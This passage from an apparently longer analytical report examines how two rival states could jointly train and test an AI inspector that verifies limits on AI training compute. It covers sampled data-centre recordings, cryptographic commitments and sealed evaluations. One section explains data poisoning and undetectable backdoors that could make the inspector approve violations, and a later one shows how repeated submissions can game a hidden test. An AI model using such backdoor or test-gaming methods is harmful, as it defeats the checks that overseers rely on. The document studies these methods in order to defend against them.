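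If all 100 deployed warheads are identical fakes, the five will match perfectly and the inspectors will accept a false reference. With 90 fakes, there is still a 58% chance that all five are false. But a host that deployed so many fakes would have given up most or all of the weapons it supposedly relies on. The protection therefore depends on the host's need for working weapons as well as on the statistics. It is weaker if the warhead is an old type the host no longer needs, or if the host keeps its real weapons at undeclared sites.

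The host could also use a fake reference warhead to make the test more lenient, because the device learns from the references how much variation to accept. It has to learn this because genuine warheads differ, which is partly why Fetter and Cochran want several references. They calculate that a change of a thousandth of an inch in the thickness of a uranium part could change one important signal by more than 10%.

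Suppose five genuine warheads give readings of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. A rule that accepts anything within three standard deviations of the average would accept readings from about 95 to 105. If the host replaces the warhead that reads 101 with a fake that reads 60, the same rule would accept readings from about 38 to 145. Fetter and Cochran propose comparing each reference warhead with all the others, then each pair with the rest, and so on, before using any of them. In this example, the reading of 60 would stand out immediately.

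Either A or B could trick the other by supplying misleading examples. If A labeled a few very strange jobs as lawful, the detector might learn to accept almost anything.

### Records from a working data centre

A's chips are expensive and A needs them for real work, so records drawn at random from a working data centre should show real work, for much the same reason that a deployed missile should carry a real warhead. There is precedent for this kind of access in the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

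However, a data centre can change jobs in seconds, so A could put on a show whenever B announced a measurement. A and B should record everything first and choose afterwards:

1. Sensors that both sides have examined record every chip throughout the day, and A stores the encrypted recordings.
2. At the end of the day, A publishes a commitment to them, so that it can't alter them later.
3. A and B pick chips and times at random.
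4. A gives those recordings to a sealed system, which checks them against the commitment.

If a hidden run took up 5% of the chips' time, 59 randomly chosen recordings would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run.

Shavit proposes a related scheme in which each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would then check the copies from a random sample of chips against declared training runs. This requires tracking chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

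Labels are harder to confirm for recordings than for warheads. An object's position on an active missile is evidence that it is a warhead, but a recording's position in the daily log shows only that the chip really did something. A still has to say whether that was training or inference. To check the label, the sealed system could re-run random parts of the declared job and see whether they produce the declared results, a method Baker and colleagues describe. The system would then need the job's code and data as well as the recording.

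Random draws also provide few examples of violations if A is obeying the agreement, so A would have to offer old recordings of training runs above the cap. The best choice might be the run that produced a model A's customers use, because A can't easily fake a model that works. The sealed system could re-run parts of the training on the same kind of chip and compare the power use with the recording.

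A can't check B's intelligence readings in a similar way, because A has no list of B's sources to sample at random and B can't reveal how it made the recordings. B could instead use these readings as a guide to stage a training run with the same features on its own chips, then submit a recording of that run from sensors that A can inspect. This recording would be less realistic, but A would have some reason to believe it.

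### What a commitment fixes

A commitment uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single reading changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically find a second set of data with the same fingerprint. If A publishes the fingerprint today and reveals the data next year, B can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether A has changed anything.

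A fingerprint alone doesn't hide data that B could guess. If A commits to a whole number between 0 and 99, B can calculate all 100 fingerprints and find the one that matches. A therefore adds random filler before calculating the fingerprint. The secret template takes up 288 of the 512 bits available on Glaser and colleagues' punched card, and filler chosen by the host takes up 208.

Commitments would stop A from replacing a recording after learning that B had picked it, or from rewriting its training examples after seeing which violations the inspector missed. But they don't show that the data was true, since A can commit to a false recording as easily as to a real one. They also don't show that A has committed to everything it has.

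Some collections have an expected total, so missing items can be detected. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes should produce 288 a day, so a day with 280 needs an explanation. Compute accounting provides such a total for a whole data centre.

Baker and colleagues explain why that total is imprecise. AI chips may run at less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well it is programmed. If A says a job ran at 40% when it ran at 80%, half the chip time A attributes to the job is free for something else. One remedy is to assume every declared job ran as efficiently as such a job plausibly can, and ask A to explain the remaining time.

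### Leaving out a kind of violation

No such total exists for kinds of violation. A could submit every recording it has ever made, with commitments to all of them, and still omit a disguise it has planned but never used. The omission could greatly help A evade detection, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was much better at catching the most difficult disguise when its training had included examples of that disguise.

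A has the least reason to supply the examples that would catch A. B should therefore be free to add its own, and each side should have a team that works out how the other might cheat. If A and B have thought of the same trick and both hope to use it, each has a reason to withhold examples of it, and only a third country or independent researchers would be likely to supply them.

The model also has to be trained on B's examples. If a company in A's country runs the training, it could drop B's 20 intelligence readings and claim to have used them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this kind of false claim. The trainer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A checker then re-runs parts of the training. Models temporarily do unusually well on examples they have just learned from, so the checker also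 tests whether each saved copy does this on the examples it was supposedly just trained on.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. But Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less computation than repeating the training will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. B's 20 readings among 20,000 lawful records would be such a change. Their method also requires a checker who can see the training data and keep it secret, so for A and B the check would have to run inside a sealed system.

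*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a more precise record. Its software takes a fingerprint of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the model at every step, links these in a chain, and replays random steps to confirm that the declared training produces the next model. A checker can then ask whether the training included a particular example. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

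Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to make research more trustworthy. Their faster version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter disguised software running on the trainer's own computer. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but B shouldn't assume it about A's intelligence service. Even a genuine record would show only which examples were used to train the inspector, not which ones A withheld.

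### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoned examples can do more damage than missing ones because they can teach the inspector something false. The worst result would be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present. An inspector with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still approve a violation containing the signal.

Recent work suggests that A could corrupt the inspector without controlling much of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 harmful documents were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes, however much clean data the models were also trained on. Anthropic, which took part in the work, notes that it tested only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Making an inspector misjudge a complicated record might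 be harder. Still, B can't rely on its own honest data to counteract A's.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. A and B therefore can't make the inspector safe by checking each side's examples separately. They have to examine the combined examples and the model trained on them.

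Two theoretical results limit what testing can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a restricted class of deep networks, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads every parameter.

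Both results concern a dishonest trainer, who has more power than someone who only supplies examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through the data alone would probably leave traces that existing methods can detect. A and B therefore have good reason not to let either side run the training alone. A clean test result is also no substitute for knowing how the model was made.

### Making data and random choices together

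If A and B produce an example together, neither has to rely on the other's account of it. They could rent chips at a neutral site, agree on the jobs, watch each other set up the sensors and keep identical copies of the recordings, which would make it hard for either side to add a false label. But neither would bring its secret chips or its best disguise, so these examples would have the same weakness as joint warhead simulations, which are realistic only if the host reveals secrets.

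For material that isn't secret, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample to its origin. A could show where a text appears in a large public dataset, or supply the program that generated a synthetic example. A could have tampered with a public source beforehand, so they suggest accepting only datasets old enough that tampering would have required years of planning.

Training also involves random choices, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend taking these out of the trainer's hands, and one way is for several parties to generate the random numbers together. A and B can do this with a commitment:

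1. A secretly picks a number between 0 and 99, say 17, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. B announces its own number, say 58.
3. A reveals the 17, and B checks it against the commitment.
4. They add the numbers to get 75, and subtract 100 whenever the total reaches 100 or more.

The result is random if either side picks its number at random, because A had to choose first and B couldn't see A's choice. A could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the two sides should treat a refusal as a breach. They can use the same procedure to choose which recordings to draw from a data centre.

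Baker and colleagues regard showing the model its examples in random order as a powerful defence against manipulation that depends on their sequence. Random ordering doesn't help against examples that do harm in any order.

### Limits on each side's influence

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can greatly distort a simple average of the updates. Suppose A's honest update to a parameter is 3 and B's is 5, so the average is 4. If A sends 1,003 instead, the average becomes 504. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) calls averaging catastrophically fragile for this reason.

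*FedLNS* (2026) describes the usual defences. The coordinator can take the median of the updates instead of their average, keep only updates close to the majority, limit the size of each update, or compare each one with a reference update calculated from trusted data.

Most of these methods need more than two participants. With updates of 3, 4 and 5, the median is 4, and if the first participant sends 1,003 instead of 3, the median only rises to 5. But the median of two numbers is their average, so if A sends 1,003 and B sends 5, the result is still 504. Two rivals also have no majority, so when their updates disagree, the coordinator can't tell which is wrong.

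A size limit does work with two sides. If no update may exceed 10, A's 1,003 becomes 10 and the average is 7.5, which is wrong, but not wildly so. But A could still push in the same direction every round, and a small update can still do harm. Limiting A to a small share of the examples doesn't reliably help either, given what Souly and colleagues found.

The reference update looks more promising because A and B could calculate it from examples they had made together. The coordinator would then give less weight to an update that pointed in a very different direction. But B's intelligence readings are valuable because they differ from anything the two sides would produce in public, so even honest readings might lead to such an update. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) reports that some robust methods also work less well when the participants'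 data differ, as A's and B's are bound to.

### Training with and without one side's data

Another defence is to measure how A's examples affect the model. Inside a sealed system, A and B could train one inspector on B's examples and the jointly made ones, and a second on all of these plus A's, then test both on the same items. If the second missed many violations that the first caught, B would have reason to suspect A's data without anyone having to look at it.

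*BaFFLe* (2020) applies a similar idea to federated learning. After each round, participants compare the new shared model with the previous one on their own data, and reject the new one if it behaves unexpectedly. This works even when nobody can see the individual updates.

Some difference between the two inspectors is normal, because A's data should teach the inspector something. The two sides would have to agree in advance how much difference is acceptable and on which kinds of item. The method should be much better at detecting a general loss of accuracy than a backdoor, because the two inspectors may agree on every test item if none contains the signal that triggers the backdoor.

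Given Clarke and colleagues' finding, an inspector trained on A's examples alone could look harmless even if those examples would create a backdoor when combined with B's. The comparison therefore has to include the inspector trained on all the examples.

A and B could also keep separate inspectors permanently, each trained on the joint examples and only one side's secret ones. A's secret examples could then never corrupt the inspector trained on B's. Suppose both inspectors examine A's data centre. If an alarm from either counts as a violation, A can't hide anything by poisoning its own inspector, but B can poison its own to accuse A falsely. If both have to raise the alarm, B can't do that, but A can block every true accusation. It would be safer to treat a disagreement between the inspectors as grounds for a closer inspection, not as a verdict.

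### Screening updates that nobody can see

Many of these defences require somebody to inspect each side's contribution, which secure aggregation prevents. *FORTA* (2025) points out that protection against malicious participants requires visible updates, while privacy requires hidden ones. If a random mask hides A's 1,003, the coordinator sees a meaningless number. After adding up the masked updates, it can see that the total is strange but not who caused it. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this limits the coordinator's ability to detect malicious behaviour.

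Researchers have found partial ways around this. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a group-testing method that examines combined updates from different groups and identifies which participant is present whenever something goes wrong. *SAFELearning* (2021) reports that its screening of hidden updates stopped backdoors completely in most cases when the share of attackers was fairly low.

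Neither condition suits two rivals. They can be split into groups of one, which hide nothing, or put in a single group that contains everybody. If one of them is dishonest, half the participants are attackers. Secure aggregation can't hide two rivals' updates from each other, so A could inspect B's update for signs of poisoning, but it could also try to recover B's intelligence readings from it.

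A and B can avoid part of the conflict by letting a program screen the updates. Inside a sealed system, or with secret sharing, agreed software could measure the size of each update, compare it with the reference and test the new model, then release only "accept" or "reject", so neither side would see the other's update. But they would have to write the rules before seeing the data, and anyone who knows the rules can try to prepare examples that satisfy them.

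Baker and colleagues suggest keeping material in secure storage so that inspectors can examine it again when better methods exist. That could deter a cheat who can pass today's checks but can't predict the checks used five years from now. B's intelligence readings would then also have to stay in the sealed system for five years. And if the software rejected those readings on the first day, B couldn't contest the decision without revealing them to somebody.

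## How to test the inspector without showing the test examples

If A and B trained the inspector without secret data, they would avoid most disputes over false labels and poisoned data. They would still need to see it catch violations before relying on it, and each side's most convincing tests are the ones it least wants to show. B would like to test the inspector on its intelligence readings from an undeclared data centre. Each side would also like to test it on the disguise its own specialists think would work best, which is the one that side would use if it decided to cheat.

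A test example also loses its value once developers have it, because they can train on it, even by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test examples to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing those models online. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the content of a safety test can deliberately train a model to behave well on that test alone.

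### How many violations a test needs

The figure of about 300 violations for a miss rate below 1% is one case of a general rule. If an inspector's true miss rate is $p$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent violations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score still leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

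| Violations tested, all caught | What the test supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | miss rate below 14% |
| 60 | below 5% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number needed for "below 1%" from 300 to about 475.

If the 300 examples consist of 75 of each of four disguises, a perfect score supports a miss rate below 4% for any one of those disguises and provides no evidence about a fifth. The examples must also be independent, because 300 short recordings cut from the same training run provide little more evidence than one.

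Suppose A has records of 40 separate training runs above the cap, all from before the agreement, and is willing to show B 20 of them. Even if the inspector caught all 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. If A could test it on all 40 without showing them to anyone, a perfect score would lower that upper bound to about 7%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 60 runs, more than A has. If the developers see the first 20 before they finish a new version, A has to find other runs to test it.

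A limit of 14% may still be enough to deter a cheat who can't predict which violations the inspector will miss, since the chance of getting caught would be at least 86%.

### Testing at home or through a third party

The simplest way to keep examples secret is for each side to test its own copy of the inspector at home, as Schneier suggests, and announce only "pass" or "fail". But the other side has to take the announcement on trust, and having a copy of the inspector could help a cheat practise evading it.

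A third party could hold both the inspector and the examples. Truong and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for face recognition. It tests every company's software on the same images, which it keeps secret from the companies, often even after the test. This works because the companies regard NIST as neutral, but a rival of the United States would not. Any organisation that held the most sensitive examples of both A and B would also be a target for spies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P⁴Bench* that people have to trust the organiser of a private test to check the questions, run the test, mark the answers and report the scores.

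Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The makers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, do this. A and B could publish the broad kinds of violation in the test, the number of examples of each, how they chose the examples and the passing score. B would have to describe the kinds of violation loosely enough not to reveal what its sensors can detect.

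### Publishing only hashes of the answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes a test that anyone can use and whose answers stay secret. It is meant for measuring whether a model knows dangerous things, for example about biological weapons, where a published list of questions and answers would itself be a manual. It works like this:

1. Experts write questions that have one short, exact and obscure answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.
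2. Each expert combines the answer with its question, calculates a hash (the kind of fingerprint used in commitments), and sends the question and the hash to an auditor.
3. The experts answer one another's questions and hash those answers too. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts agree, and never sees an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the questions and hashes. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and comparing.

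Somebody who doesn't know an answer can still guess, so Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash function. One suggested setting takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying a million chemical names on that core would take almost two years.

The method fails completely for an inspector because its answer is always "violation" or "no violation". An attacker can hash "violation" for each record, and wherever the hash doesn't match, the answer must be "no violation". At a minute per hash, recovering 300 answers takes five hours. Adding secret random filler, as in a commitment, would prevent this, but then nobody could check an answer until the owner revealed the filler.

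Hashmarks would also expose A and B's secret records, because it publishes the test questions and hides only the answers. In A and B's test, each question put to the inspector is itself a secret record.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) discusses hiding both the model and the test data. A cryptographic proof could show that a model achieved a certain score on a dataset that outsiders know only by its hash. The score means nothing by itself, because nobody else knows how hard the dataset is. But such scores allow a fair comparison between two versions of a model, so A could prove to B that a new inspector does better than the old one on the same hidden records.

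### The cost of a sealed test

Rajore and colleagues built a system that lets the owner of a model and the owner of a test choose whether to trust one of themselves, a third party, an enclave, or nobody. They timed Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on short texts. Each text took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine run by a third party and 0.054 seconds in an enclave. With cryptography that splits the computation between the two owners, each text took 12.3 seconds, and the full test of 5,153 texts required the owners to exchange about 199 terabytes of data.

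That is 230 times slower than the ordinary machine, but a test is a much smaller job than training. At the same rate, 300 examples would take about an hour and 12 terabytes of data. Two governments could manage that, and neither would have to trust a chip that the other might have tampered with. However, a data centre's logs are much longer than these texts, a capable inspector would be much larger than Llama 2 7B, and protection against a party that sends false messages would require more time and data.

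### Pilots with AI companies

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a sealed test in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe it as a rehearsal in which GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the parties spent most of the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its data.

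*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a permanent record of the result. The enclave publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, so that later users can check that their model is the one that was scored. A and B would need a similar record so that B could tell if A replaced the inspector after it passed.

In the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. On one benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, which also had room for longer inputs. A and B should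 therefore test the exact version they will use.

The first sealed test with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserved prompts that no model had processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate one with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the model's parameters, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that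 nobody published a score.

Trask, Messing and colleagues reported that the extra computation was less than 5%. As in 2024, the slow part was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

Google also didn't want to show all the software that runs its model, but hidden software might copy AVERI's prompts and send them out. The solution lets a party hide parts of its code as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. The pilot couldn't fully apply this to Gemini because rewriting the model's software with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

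Two rivals would have to be more careful, because this test ran in Google's own cloud and Google's services signed and checked the proof of which code had run. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could evaluate each other's models this way, though they too doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough.

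A and B have an easier task in one respect, because the inspector belongs to both of them, whereas Gemini belongs to Google. If they trained the inspector without secrets, both can read all its code and parameters. This mostly removes the problem of hidden code and leaves only the test examples to protect. The problem remains if part of the inspector was trained on secret records and has to stay sealed.

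### What a score gives away

Suppose B tests an inspector on 300 violations in a sealed system and both sides receive these results:

| Disguise | Tested | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 |
| Training slowed down | 75 | 75 |
| Training mixed with inference | 75 | 74 |
| Training in short bursts | 75 | 42 |

Anyone planning to cheat now knows to train in short bursts. They would have learned much less from the overall score of 89%, and even less from "fail". But the developers need the detailed results to repair the inspector. A and B could release details only for versions that fail, since they won't use those, and release only "pass" for the version they adopt. Cheaters could still learn from the old details, because the disguise that was hardest to catch before the repair may still be the hardest afterwards. Requiring the inspector to pass on each disguise separately would at least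 limit how badly it can do on the hardest one.

An overall score can reveal individual answers if somebody asks for it twice. In Bricman's example, a test discloses only how many answers are correct. An attacker changes one answer and resubmits the list, and if the total falls, the old answer was right.

A could use the same trick to learn about B's secret examples. It could submit an altered inspector that reports a violation only when a record resembles the power use of one secret site. If the score is 20 out of 300, B probably has 20 recordings of that site. A would have found out where B was watching even though the sealed system worked perfectly. B should therefore approve every version before it runs on the test examples, and limit how many versions A can submit. A score between 0 and 300 can reveal about eight bits of information, compared with only one for a pass or fail.

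### Fitting a hidden test

Repeated testing can also make a bad inspector look good. Suppose half of 300 hidden records are violations, and a developer submits 1,000 inspectors that answer at random. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The developer reverses the answers of those that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined inspector will score about 93% on the hidden test but would be right only half the time on new records. The developer needs only the scores to do this, not the records. Honest developers can do the same thing more slowly and without meaning to, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. *CapBencher* notes that hiding a private benchmark's examples doesn't prevent overfitting through feedback.

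*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a hidden test safely for longer. The developer can access the test only through a program that compares each version's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden examples. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times before the test is used up. The guarantee comes from differential privacy: if a score barely depends on any one example, a developer can't use it to fit that example. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions the program can safely answer this way grows with the square of the number of examples, while under ordinary reuse it grows only in proportion to the number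 of examples.

This works for records of lawful work, which A and B have in large numbers, but not for a few hundred violations. With a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each example, the program would typically have to change the reported number of misses by about ten, which is too much when A and B want to tell zero misses from three.

For violations, they could reveal only whether a version passed. Suppose a version passes if it misses nothing, and the developers stop at the first pass. Every earlier result is then "fail", which can't steer them towards particular examples. If they submit up to ten versions, the chance of wrongly passing one with a miss rate of 1% or more is at most ten times the chance for a single version. Keeping the total below 5% means keeping the chance for each version below 0.5%, which takes about 530 violations. Using fresh violations for each of the ten versions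 would take at least 3,000 in total. The drawback of revealing only pass or fail is that the developers have to work out for themselves why a version failed.

### Rejection without reasons

Suppose B tests the inspector privately, announces that it failed and refuses to say why. B may have an honest reason, such as the inspector having missed a reading that came from a spy. B may also want to block the agreement, or to delay it while its own training runs continue. Worse, in a mutual agreement, B might reject the inspector because the test showed it would catch the violation B is planning.

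There is a case for accepting B's word. B has to stake its security on the inspector, and nobody can oblige it to rely on a tool that it believes to be faulty. But if neither side ever has to give reasons, either can reject every version and blame the technology. A and B could agree on a procedure that makes a false rejection harder to sustain:

1. Before the test, B publishes a commitment to its examples and labels, and both sides agree on the pass mark.
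2. A sealed system runs the test and announces the result, so B can't report a failure that never happened.
3. If the inspector fails, the system picks a few of the missed examples at random. Reviewers whom both sides accept examine them on B's premises and report only whether each one is a real violation and a fair test.
4. If B won't show an example to any reviewer, it has a fixed time to reproduce the failure with a staged training run that both sides can watch.
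5. The next version faces the same committed examples. If it passes, B can't reject it by producing a new secret set without going through the same steps.

The third step guards against B filling the test with lawful records labelled as violations, or with recordings too poor for any inspector to judge. Rajore and colleagues suggest auditing a private test by opening a random sample of the committed examples. If 5% of B's 300 examples were bad, the reviewers would have to open about 55 to have a 95% chance of finding one. They could open far fewer if they looked only at the examples the inspector missed. If it missed 12 and B had faked half of those, opening three would expose at least one fake 91% of the time. The reviewers would learn some of the inspector's weaknesses, but only in a version that A and B will not use.

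Even an honest B might be unable to prove its case, because the missed reading could come from a source too sensitive to show any outsider and be too unusual to stage. Outsiders couldn't tell from that one example whether the objection was honest. They should be able to tell over time, because an honest objection ends when the inspector improves, while a side that wants no agreement has to keep finding new ones. A and B could therefore allow each side one or two rejections that it never has to explain. A side that still objected after that would have to show its evidence to the reviewers or accept human inspectors in place of the AI.
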